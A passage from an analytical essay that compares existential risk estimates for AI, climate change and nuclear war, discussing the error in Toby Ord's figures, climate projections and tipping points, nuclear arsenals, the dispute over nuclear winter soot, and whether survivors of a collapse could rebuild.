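AI still ranks above climate change at the limits of Ord's own margin of error. If the risk from AI is a third of his estimate and the risk from climate change is three times his estimate, they are 3.3% and 0.3%, a ratio of eleven. A tenfold error in only one estimate would still leave the risk from AI at least ten times as high. If his AI estimate is ten times too high and his climate estimate ten times too low, both risks are 1%, and larger errors in those directions would reverse the order. The same holds for AI and nuclear war. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests, half in jest, that the true values could be ten to fifty times higher or lower.

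Aird observes that a risk that is already high cannot be a hundred times higher. The AI figure can rise at most tenfold before it reaches certainty, but it could fall by any amount, so correcting a larger error in it would narrow the gap. The figures for climate change and nuclear war could each rise a thousandfold. An error that affects all three equally, such as a general tendency to pessimism, would not change their order.

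A statistical effect called the optimiser's curse is another reason to distrust the highest figure. When people compare many uncertain estimates, the highest is likely to be too high, and the effect is greater for less certain estimates. A post on the EA Forum applied this idea to existential risk estimates in June 2026.

Suppose that dangers of this kind typically carry a risk of 1 in 10,000, give or take a factor of ten. Suppose also that estimates are typically out by a factor of three for climate risk and ten for AI risk, with errors symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Combining these assumptions with Ord's figures by Bayes' rule gives an average risk of about 1.2% for AI and 0.1% for climate change. If estimates of AI risk are typically out by a factor of a hundred, the AI figure drops to about 0.3%. AI risk is then about eleven or three times climate risk, down from a hundred times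 in Ord's figures. It remains larger because greater uncertainty also leaves more room for a high value. A sceptic who starts from a much lower figure for AI than for climate change could still get the opposite order.

Ord remarks in *The Precipice* that someone who puts the AI risk at 1 in 100 is not far from his own estimate of 1 in 10, since it takes little evidence to move a person from one to the other. The evidence would have to multiply the odds by 11, compared with 111 for someone starting at 1 in 1,000. A few strong pieces of evidence could produce even the larger shift, in either direction.

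The comparison so far covers only direct risk. Ord's guesses put climate change closer to AI when each is measured by how much total existential risk would fall if it were removed. Aird reports Ord's estimate that the total would fall by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points if climate change were not an issue over the next century. (Ord's wording could also mean a percentage of the total risk, which would be about a sixth as much, but Aird thinks that reading unlikely.) Removing the direct risk from AI would lower the total by about 9.1 points. At the top of Ord's range for climate change, AI's effect is only about nine times as large, so a single tenfold error would be enough to put climate change ahead.

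## The case that climate change is the dominant long-run risk

Writers who rate climate change well above Ord's 1 in 1,000 point out that warming is already happening, that its effects will outlast every present government, and that few researchers have studied its worst outcomes. Their case has four premises:

1. Warming is under way and almost certain to continue.
2. Some of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air, and the seas go on rising, for thousands of years.
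3. Extreme warming is unlikely but possible.
4. Food shortages, migration and conflict could bring down societies long before the planet becomes too hot to live on.

Together these premises suggest that climate change could cause a global catastrophe. It would be the dominant existential risk if the survivors also had a substantial chance of never recovering, and if the resulting risk were higher than the risk from AI or nuclear war.

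Ord divides the problem into three questions: how much carbon people will emit, how much warming that carbon will cause, and how much damage the warming will do. Scientists know far more about the first two than about the third.

### Emissions and warming by 2100

The world has warmed by roughly 1.4°C since pre-industrial times, as The Straits Times reported in *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action, UN chief warns*. In its annual comparison of governments' climate promises with their goals, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded in October 2026 that warming will pass 1.5°C, the stricter of the two limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Even on the lowest path still open, warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C, according to UNEP's executive summary, which Desdemona Despair reposted as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). That path requires countries to cut emissions by 45% between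 2025 and 2035, but their pledges add up to a cut of 11–15%.

The table shows UNEP's last three projections for 2100. The 2026 figures come from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) and the earlier ones from *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), a summary by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency.

| UNEP report | Current policies | National pledges met in full |
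|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Changes in method account for 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025. The outlook under the pledges then worsened, partly because the United States left the Paris Agreement and partly because UNEP revised past emissions upwards. If countries also met their long-term net-zero targets, warming would reach about 2.1°C. Under current policies, temperatures would keep rising after 2100.

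Emissions are growing more slowly than they used to. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) gives average growth of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8% a year since 2016. The total for 2025 was about the same as for 2024, but the margin of error is too wide to tell whether emissions have peaked. AI may raise emissions, because data centres use a great deal of electricity, or lower them by helping to develop cleaner technology.

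These projections establish the first premise about as firmly as a forecast for the century can. No forecast about AI or nuclear war has comparable support. But only warming of roughly 2 to 3°C is nearly certain. For climate change to cause an existential catastrophe, either warming would have to be much greater or societies would have to be so fragile that moderate warming would break them.

Ord's first reason for lowering his estimate of the danger is that the world is heading for lower emissions than many of the direst predictions assumed. Those predictions used RCP 8.5, the highest-emissions path of the four standard scenarios that climate scientists long worked with. Ord said in 2024 that the world was clearly not on that path and was heading somewhere between the lowest two. UNEP's estimate of 2.8°C is slightly less comforting, because it falls in the middle of the 2.1–3.5°C range that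 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives for a later version of the second-lowest path. On current policies, then, the world is near the top of Ord's range, and it would move towards the middle only if governments kept promises they have so far been slow to act on.

### Climate sensitivity and the hottest outcomes

If nothing else changed, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and clouds change too. These feedbacks make climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling, higher and hard to estimate. For forty years scientists put its likely range at 1.5 to 4.5°C. Ord explains that "likely" meant only a two-thirds chance, which left about one chance in six that sensitivity was above 4.5°C. In its latest full assessment the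 IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C and gave a 95% chance that the true value is below 5°C.

Each doubling adds about the same amount of warming, so once the climate has settled,

warming = S × log₂(C / C₀)

where S is climate sensitivity, C is the concentration of carbon dioxide and C₀ is the pre-industrial concentration. After two doublings, the old range implies 3 to 9°C of warming and the new one 5 to 8°C. A mild outcome has become less likely, and so has an extreme one.

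Extreme outcomes matter most for existential risk, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose there is a 90% chance of warming below 4°C, which would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to an existential catastrophe; a 9% chance of 4–6°C, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe; and a 1% chance of more than 6°C, with a 1 in 20 chance. The three bands contribute 0.0009%, 0.009% and 0.05% to the total risk, so the hottest 1% of cases account for more than four-fifths of it. If scientists halved their estimate of the chance of warming above 6°C and moved the difference to the middle band, the total risk would fall by about 40%, while the average forecast would hardly change. This is why Ord gives the narrower range so much weight.

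*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the best-known scientific paper on the worst outcomes, gives a more pessimistic account of the same research. It cites the IPCC for an 18% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. That figure is hard to reconcile with a 5% chance of exceeding 5°C, because 13 percentage points would have to lie between 4.5 and 5°C. If higher values are less likely, at least as many would lie between 4 and 4.5°C, which would put nearly a third of the probability above 4°C, the top of the likely range. The 18% figure fits the old range much better.

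Kemp and colleagues argue more convincingly that cutting emissions may not keep greenhouse gas concentrations low. Thawing permafrost releases methane and carbon dioxide, drought and fire release carbon from the Amazon, and the land and oceans may absorb a smaller share of what people emit. Estimating climate sensitivity more precisely does not help predict how high concentrations will go. They also cite simulations in which one type of low cloud suddenly disappears at very high concentrations, adding about 8°C of warming, though they describe such effects as largely speculative.

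The two sides also use "extreme" for different temperatures. For Kemp and colleagues, extreme climate change begins at 3°C by 2100, only slightly above UNEP's projection for current policies. Halstead, in the fullest case against treating climate change as an existential risk, concentrates on warming above 6°C. The IPCC range for the second-lowest path implies about a one in twenty chance of warming above 3.5°C by 2100. A person can therefore think that extreme warming is quite likely in Kemp's sense and very unlikely in Halstead's.

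### Effects that last for thousands of years

Temperatures stay high after people stop emitting carbon dioxide. To get back to 1.5°C of warming by 2100 after even the smallest overshoot, countries would have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and store it permanently. That is about eight years' worth of global emissions, and UNEP doubts whether anyone can remove and store that much. Every further five years of emissions at the present rate raises peak warming by about 0.1°C.

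Some changes would persist even if people brought the temperature down. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system shifts to a new state, often irreversibly. The IPCC has identified 15 parts of the system that may have one. According to UNEP's 2026 summary, each extra fraction of a degree increases the risk to parts including ice sheets, permafrost carbon, ocean circulation and coral reefs. Crossing one threshold can also make crossing another more likely, which scientists call a tipping cascade.

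Ice sheets are the clearest example. Kemp and colleagues describe modelling in which the West Antarctic ice sheet starts to shrink irreversibly at about 2°C of warming and does not regain its present shape even if temperatures return to today's level. At 6 to 9°C, the much larger East Antarctic sheet could slowly melt, raising the seas by more than 40 metres.

In a separate assessment of overshoot published in September 2026, UNEP warned that on small islands "the collapse of habitability has already begun" (quoted in Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*). The seas may rise another 5 to 10 centimetres by 2050, which UNEP expects to double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific. For people who lose their country, the loss is effectively permanent.

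The effects of climate change could last a very long time without depriving humanity of most of its potential. A sea-level rise of 40 metres would submerge many of the world's great cities, but this would take many centuries, and people could rebuild inland. The long duration matters more for a society that has already collapsed, because it would have to rebuild on a hotter planet with less predictable harvests and could not wait for the old climate to return.

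### How societies could fail

Kemp and colleagues give four reasons to fear that climate change could lead to a global catastrophe. It has played a part in the fall or transformation of many past societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions. It could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. It could weaken many countries at once, so that their crises reinforce each other, as banks' losses did in the financial crisis of 2007–08. And it could leave humanity unable to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war.

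Food is the best-documented link between warming and wider crisis. In one study, the yearly chance that harvests in the four main maize-growing regions fall by more than a tenth rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. After such a failure, governments might ban food exports to protect their own people, as some have done in past shortages. Prices would rise further in poor countries that import food, and hungry people would riot or leave. If some of those countries already had weak governments and hostile neighbours, the crisis could spread through war as well as trade.

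Kemp and colleagues also map where this might happen. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. By 2070 the number could reach 2 billion if emissions and population growth are both high. Many of the affected countries are politically fragile today, and some have nuclear weapons or laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. The map relies on today's measures of fragility, which may be poor guides to 2070. Kemp and colleagues also advise care in drawing lessons from historical cases, since early farming societies could not rely on global trade when a harvest failed.

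Attempts to limit the damage could create new dangers. Governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or an economic collapse then stopped the spraying, the warming it had offset would return quickly. The spraying could therefore improve the most likely outcome but make the worst one worse.

To find out how likely such chains are, Kemp and colleagues propose research in four areas: how hot the Earth could become over the very long term, how warming could cause mass deaths, how social crises spread, and how to assess all this together with other global dangers. They suggest testing models of food, trade and finance against standard disaster scenarios, much as regulators test banks. They also want the IPCC to write its first special report on catastrophic climate change.

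Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied sceptically to the proposal in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agree that researchers should study catastrophes but object that the figure of 2 billion people relies on a high-emissions scenario, which assumes a coal-dependent world with no climate policy. On a more plausible path, they expect climate damage to cost between 2% and 15% of world output in 2100. Even in a pessimistic economic scenario, income per person more than doubles in most countries by then. If a country's income per person doubled and climate damage reduced it by 15%, its people would still be 70% richer than today.

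These economic estimates are good evidence that gradual damage would leave most countries richer than they are now, but they are poor evidence about collapse because the models behind them leave out the wars, state failures and financial crises that worry Kemp and colleagues. The models also assume steady growth and subtract some damage from it, so they cannot project a permanent end to growth.

Kemp and colleagues answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that disaster could arise at any of five stages: emissions, the Earth's response, the effects on people, the fragility of societies, and human reactions. Suppose each stage independently has a 99% chance of going well. The chance that all five go well is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

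The 99% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. At 99.9% for each stage, the chance of catastrophe falls to 0.5%. The calculation also assumes that one failure is enough. High emissions would do limited harm if the climate responded weakly, and a severe harvest failure might do limited harm to well-prepared societies. If a catastrophe required two particular stages to fail, each with a 1% chance, the chance of both failing would be only 0.01%. But the stages are not independent, as the authors say. Hungry countries are more fragile, and fragile countries react badly, so one failure makes the next more likely.

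Even a 5% chance of catastrophe does not show that climate change is a large existential risk. Kemp and colleagues define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population, about two billion people, and severe disruption of systems such as food supply. The survivors might still rebuild. Ord gave a 2% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would end human potential. If the same 2% applied to a climate catastrophe, a 5% chance of one would produce an existential risk of 0.1%, which is the figure for climate change in Ord's table. Someone could therefore accept both the warning in *Climate Endgame* and Ord's estimate.

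### The search for a route to extinction

In *The Precipice*, Ord found only one known way that climate change might kill everyone, a feedback in which warmer oceans evaporate faster and the extra water vapour traps more heat, until the planet becomes uninhabitable. Research at the time suggested that this probably would not happen, though he could not rule it out. He also thought that even 20°C of warming would leave many coastal areas habitable all year round. His 1 in 1,000 estimate therefore mainly reflects the possibility that scientists have missed something.

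Halstead reached a similar view in *Climate change & longtermism* (2022), a report he wrote as research for a book on longtermism, the view that influencing the very long-term future is a key moral priority. He argues that even extreme warming would not destroy world agriculture, though it would impose large costs on the poorest countries. He accepts that there may be tipping points but thinks their effects would fall short of extinction. Nineteen experts reviewed the report, according to *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*.

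The agreement between Ord and Halstead is weaker evidence than two independent investigations would be. *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (2022), a critical essay by the philosopher Émile Torres in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, traces Ord's figure partly to unpublished research by Halstead, Ord's former colleague.

A reader of Halstead's report objected that it never mentions systemic or cascading risks, which are central to Kemp's argument. Halstead replied that *Climate Endgame* had appeared only two weeks before his own report, too late for him to discuss it, and he invited the critic to explain which points from two other papers he had failed to address. Halstead's method is to estimate how many people each effect of warming could kill. His critics think the danger comes from how these effects interact, so an analyst who finds each one survivable on its own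 could still miss a collapse.

The strongest rejoinder to both men is that researchers have not searched very hard for a route from climate change to extinction, so their failure to find one is not evidence of safety. Kemp and colleagues cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 189 discussed extreme effects or systemic risk. Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022), in *The existential risk space of climate change*, likewise find that the scientific literature defines and analyses existential climate risk poorly.

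Burgess and colleagues dispute that researchers have neglected catastrophic climate change. They found that the two most extreme emissions scenarios account for about half of all scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts. Kemp and colleagues reply that mentioning a scenario shows only what emissions a study assumed. A study of maize yields under very high emissions, for instance, may not consider how governments would respond to food shortages. Both groups can be right, because scientists have often studied the physical effects of very high emissions but seldom how societies might break down under them.

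Bayes' rule shows how much the failed search should count. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that a route to existential catastrophe exists, and let d be the chance that the research done so far would have found it. If the research has found nothing, the probability that a route exists is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the starting probability that climate change has a route to disaster, p, is 1%, and research has found no such route. If researchers have barely looked, the chance that they would have found an existing route, d, might be 10%, and the probability falls only to 0.9%. It falls to 0.5% if d is 50%, and to 0.1% if d is 90%. A lack of research is therefore a reason to keep the estimate close to its starting value, not to raise it. Kemp's argument counts against a confident figure such as 1 in 100,000, but it doesn't show that climate change is more dangerous than AI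 or nuclear war, which also have unstudied routes to disaster.

### Certain harm, lasting harm and humanity's prospects

People who put climate change first often combine three claims that need separate evidence.

One argument for ranking climate change first is that its harm is the most certain, and the evidence for this is very good. Floods, heatwaves and lost land already hurt people, and more warming is unavoidable. Nuclear war and the worst outcomes from AI may never happen. Whether certain harm deserves priority over a small chance of a far greater loss is a separate question about values.

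Another argument is that climate change lasts longest. This is true of the physical changes that people are already causing, but not of the worst outcomes that each danger could produce. Climate change would outlast a nuclear winter, which would clear within years as the soot fell out of the air. But extinction is permanent whatever causes it, and a regime locked in with the help of AI could in principle last for billions of years, far longer than melted ice or carbon dioxide would matter.

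There is only weak evidence for the remaining claim, that climate change affects humanity's long-run prospects more than AI or nuclear war does. To match Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI, climate change as a direct risk would need, for example, a 50% chance of causing a global catastrophe this century and a 20% chance that humanity would never recover from it. Neither UNEP's projections nor *Climate Endgame* supports probabilities that high. A much lower estimate for AI would narrow the gap, but nobody has yet produced a well-supported estimate that puts climate change ahead.

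Climate change has a better chance of ranking first when risks are measured by how much total existential risk would fall without them, because warming could make war, pandemics and the mishandling of new technology more likely. Ord's figures imply a total existential risk of about 18%, which would fall by 9.1 percentage points without the risk from AI. Even if warming were responsible for every other existential risk, removing it would lower the total by only 7.8 points. To outweigh AI, warming would also have to make AI more dangerous, perhaps by straining relations between the countries that build it.

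Climate change might also influence humanity's trajectory without causing a collapse. Kemp and colleagues cite research that links environmental stress and natural disasters to "tighter" cultures, which have stricter rules and harsher punishments. If decades of disasters made people more willing to accept authoritarian governments, and some of those governments became permanent, warming would have helped determine which values prevail. But those governments would need some means of making their rule permanent, which warming does not provide.

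## The case that nuclear war is the dominant long-run risk

The case for ranking nuclear war first starts with the fact that the weapons already exist. Leaders of hostile states can launch many of them within minutes, and famine caused by the cold after a large war could kill far more people than the explosions.

The risk that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe is the product of three probabilities:

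R = w × c × n

In this table, w is the chance of a large nuclear war this century, c is the chance that such a war causes industrial civilisation to collapse worldwide, and n is the chance that humanity never recovers from the collapse, because the survivors either die out or never rebuild. The values are invented. The last column varies one factor and holds the other two at their middle values.

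| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large war (w) | 2% | 10% | 30% | 0.02% to 0.3% |
| Collapse (c) | 1% | 20% | 70% | 0.005% to 0.35% |
| No recovery (n) | 0.1% | 5% | 50% | 0.002% to 1% |

The middle values give a risk of 0.1%, the same as Ord's estimate. The high values give 10.5%, about the same as his estimate for AI, and the low values give 1 in 5 million. The chance of no recovery contributes most to this spread, because its high value is 500 times its low one, compared with fifteen times for the chance of war. It is reasonable for the recovery range to be the widest, because the world has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years but has never experienced the collapse of a global industrial civilisation.

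### Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, but there have been several close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Ord recounts in *The Precipice* that in 1979 four American command centres saw what looked like a massive Soviet missile attack and had only minutes to respond. Officers checked the raw data from the warning sensors and found no missiles. Someone had accidentally fed a realistic simulation into the live system. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

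This record is weak evidence of how likely war is. The probability of 81 years of peace would be 92% if the chance of war were 0.1% a year, and 44% if it were 1% a year. The long peace therefore favours the lower rate by only about two to one, but over the next hundred years the lower rate implies a 10% chance of war and the higher rate 63%.

Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of events that have yet to happen, gives a 1 in 83 (1.2%) chance of nuclear war in the coming year. But the rule assumes that every possible rate was equally plausible at the start, and another common starting assumption halves the answer. The danger also varies from year to year, and was far greater in October 1962 than in most of the 1990s. Changes in technology, including the use of AI in warning and command systems, make past decades a poorer guide to future ones.

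Near misses do not solve the problem, because counting them does not show how close any of them came to war. Someone who thinks Petrov's decision was lucky will conclude that war nearly happened, but others will reply that his superiors would have looked for confirmation before launching, so the safeguards still had several chances to work.

### Arsenals after New START

The United States and Russia hold about 90% of the world's warheads. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives 5,244 for the United States and 5,889 for Russia, including weapons in storage. Until February 2026, the New START treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, meaning those ready for use on missiles and bombers.

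New START was already failing before it expired. In February 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending its implementation of the treaty (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). A compliance report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. In September 2025, Russia offered to observe the limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026 without an American response to the offer (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

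Trump called instead for a new, modernised treaty. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported an American objection that the old treaty bound only Russia among the several nuclear powers the United States faces. Later that month, the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations on new limits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* was slightly more hopeful, citing reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking, but judged that both seemed ready to deploy more weapons. Each could add hundreds of warheads to its existing missiles within a few years, according to analysts cited in Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*.

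The end of the treaty probably raises the chance of war more than it raises the damage a war would do. A few hundred extra warheads would add little damage when each side already has enough to burn most of the other's cities. But without inspections or agreed limits, each government knows less about the other's forces and has more reason to plan for the worst.

### Expert forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe

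In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report the largest survey of specialists on nuclear risk, conducted for the Forecasting Research Institute. They surveyed 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts up to about two years ahead. The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period by 2045.

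| Group | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| US public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

If the yearly risk stayed constant, the experts' median forecast would imply a 22% chance over a hundred years, and the superforecasters' would imply about 5%. The middle half of the experts' forecasts would imply chances from 5% to 62%. Ord's 5% estimate was for full-scale war, but these figures also cover smaller wars that could kill ten million people, such as one between India and Pakistan. Ord's estimate would match the expert median if about a quarter of such catastrophes were full-scale wars.

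The experts thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause, but they spread the risk fairly evenly over five conflicts, including China–United States and India–Pakistan. They gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and said an invasion would roughly double their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe. They expected a deliberate nuclear attack of any size to quadruple the forecast, but an accidental explosion to leave the median unchanged. They also thought six policies together, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would halve the risk.

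Neither group has a record on this question, because no event of this kind has ever occurred. Good forecasters can also disagree wildly about nuclear war. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who estimated, in March 2022, the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear strike on London in the following month, with answers from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion. Expert surveys are also hard to test. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security specialists was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but an event with a one-in-five chance usually doesn't happen, so this hardly counts against them.

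A reasonable person could put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills ten million people this century at 20% or more. Few people would give a figure that high for climate change or AI killing as many in a single event. To argue that nuclear war is the largest existential risk, one must also show that a large war would often cause civilization to collapse, and that the collapse would often be permanent.

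### From burning cities to famine

Explosions and fires would kill tens or hundreds of millions of people. Estimates of billions of deaths are based on nuclear winter, in which soot rises into the stratosphere and blocks sunlight. The soot stays there for years because the stratosphere is above the weather, where no rain can wash it out.

ÓhÉigeartaigh takes his death tolls for such a famine from Xia and colleagues, whose 2022 study in *Nature Food* is the most detailed. They used a climate model to estimate how six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, would change temperature, rain and sunlight. They then used crop and fishery models to estimate harvests of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans and the catch of wild fish. From these they calculated how many calories each country would have once its food stores ran out.

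| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first three rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. Three to four years after that last war, crops would provide about 90% fewer calories. Even the smallest war would cut calories from crops by 7%, a larger drop than any since records began in 1961.

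The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food and that farmers keep feeding half of the usual grain to animals. Under those assumptions, a war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot could starve 2.5 billion people. There would be enough food for everyone after the same war if people ate all the crops now used as feed, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally around the world. Such cooperation is hard to imagine after a nuclear war, but trade need not stop completely either.

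The model leaves out radioactive fallout and the destruction of ports, power stations and fertiliser plants. It also omits the damage from ultraviolet light as the smoke clears, since hot soot destroys ozone. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites simulations in which 150 million tonnes of soot destroy about 75% of the world's ozone at the peak. More recent work found that a war producing only 5 million tonnes of soot would cause ozone losses of about 40%, nearly double the earlier estimates.

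### The dispute over soot

Scientists broadly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet severely, but they disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put there.

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons design laboratory, modelled the fires from 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they assumed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, they got roughly the same cooling as earlier studies. But when they simulated the fires themselves, almost all of the 3.7 million tonnes of soot stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather would soon remove it.

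The climate scientist Alan Robock and others objected that this team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, stopped the simulation too soon, and left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud. Reisner and colleagues responded in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), where they added simulations with more fuel and defended the wind speed and duration. They conceded that their fire was not a firestorm, a single, intense fire whose rising air draws in wind from all sides, but argued that concrete Indian and Pakistani cities were unlikely to produce one. They agreed that condensation needed more research.

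Tarshish and Romps (2022), in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, calculated that a dry plume would need to be at least 60°C warmer than the surrounding air, at roughly the height where clouds begin, to reach the stratosphere. Simulated dry plumes had only about half that temperature difference. Condensing moisture supplies the missing heat, so a simulation that omits it will keep soot below the stratosphere whatever the fire is like. But moisture also forms rain, and nobody knows how much soot the rain would bring down.

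The amount of fuel matters just as much. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) compared two cases. With 1 gram of burned fuel per square centimetre, the soot soon left the air and the world's climate did not change. With 16 grams and 100 simultaneous firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. Even then, the effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies. Few people have measured which figure is closer to the fuel load of a modern city of concrete towers.

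The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review that the US Congress requested. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not predict the outcome of any war. It judged that uncertainty accumulates from each stage to the next and is greatest for the fires and their emissions and for the response of human societies. It recommended that several teams run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

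The committee also gave reasons to doubt the largest soot estimate. Its biggest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half of the 4,400 that Xia and colleagues assume, and the committee thinks a country is more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. Some of those 2,000 warheads would hit missile silos and bases away from cities. But a much smaller war could still cause a terrible famine if Xia and colleagues' assumptions about fire are right, because in their scenarios 500 warheads on cities produce nearly a third as much soot as 4,400.

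Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that since the 1980s university scientists have tended to predict severe cooling after a nuclear war, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have tended to doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests influence their conclusions, because a first strike is less useful to a country if the resulting cooling could starve its own people. This suspicion is a reason to check the laboratories' work carefully, but it isn't evidence about how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

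Settling the dispute over soot would change the estimate of existential risk less than knowing the chance of recovery would. Suppose a large war has a 40% chance of causing a global collapse if Xia and colleagues are right about soot, and a 5% chance if they are wrong. Someone who thinks both equally likely would put the chance of collapse at 22.5%. Learning the truth would less than double that figure or cut it to just over a fifth of its value. Reasonable estimates of the chance of recovery differ by far more.

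### Whether the survivors would rebuild

In Xia and colleagues' worst scenario, about a billion of the 6.7 billion people in their model are still alive after two years, roughly the world's population in 1800. If 99% of those survivors then died, ten million people would be left, which is more than most estimates of the world's population when farming began.

Luisa Rodriguez, whose guesses Grilo used in his calculation, argued in 2020 that even a collapse that killed most of humanity would probably not lead to extinction. The survivors would live in many places, so no local disaster could kill them all. They could live for a time on what the dead had left behind, which would last longer the fewer survivors there were, while they learned to farm and fish without modern supplies. A few thousand people can also grow into a large population over centuries.

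Ord had a similar reason for his low estimate in 2020. He explained in 2024 that he knew of no scientific pathway by which a war with the arsenals of the time would cause extinction, and no solid account of how it would permanently end civilisation. In the book he expected people to survive a nuclear winter on less productive crops, greenhouse food, fish and perhaps algae. He thought New Zealand and south-eastern Australia might keep most of their technology and institutions.

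Researchers have begun to test such hopes. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* designs balanced diets from foods that people could still produce after 150 million tonnes of soot entered the atmosphere, but leaves open how much industry, energy supply and trade would survive. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself if all trade stopped, even with Australia. Such a country might have enough food but run out of imported fuel, medicines and machine parts. It would have to simplify its economy for a generation, but it would keep its libraries, engineers and government.

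Ord now expects arsenals to grow, "perhaps a long way", which weakens his reason for the low estimate. A moderate increase would probably not change the conclusion, because once smoke has blocked most of the sunlight, more smoke has less effect. A return to Cold War numbers, or a war in which countries also attacked cities in the southern hemisphere, would be more worrying. There may also be effects that nobody has modelled well. The National Academies raise the possibility that spreading snow and ice would reflect enough sunlight to cause long-lasting ice-age conditions.

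The usual reply to Rodriguez is that survivors might never rebuild industry, because much of the easily mined coal that powered the first industrial revolution is gone. They would have some advantages over the first industrialists, such as refined metal in the ruins, books that explain how engines and vaccines work, and rivers to drive generators. Nobody knows whether these would make up for the lost fuel.

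The reply matters because survivors would have many chances to recover. If a society without industry had a 10% chance of industrialising in each century, the chance that it would do so within 5,000 years would be over 99%. Natural disasters would add only about 0.5% to the risk of failure over that time, at Ord's rate of 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural risks. A permanent failure to recover therefore needs a cause that would block every attempt, and exhausted coal is one of the few candidates. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that industry cannot restart without easily mined coal should put n at about 5%, however long the survivors have.

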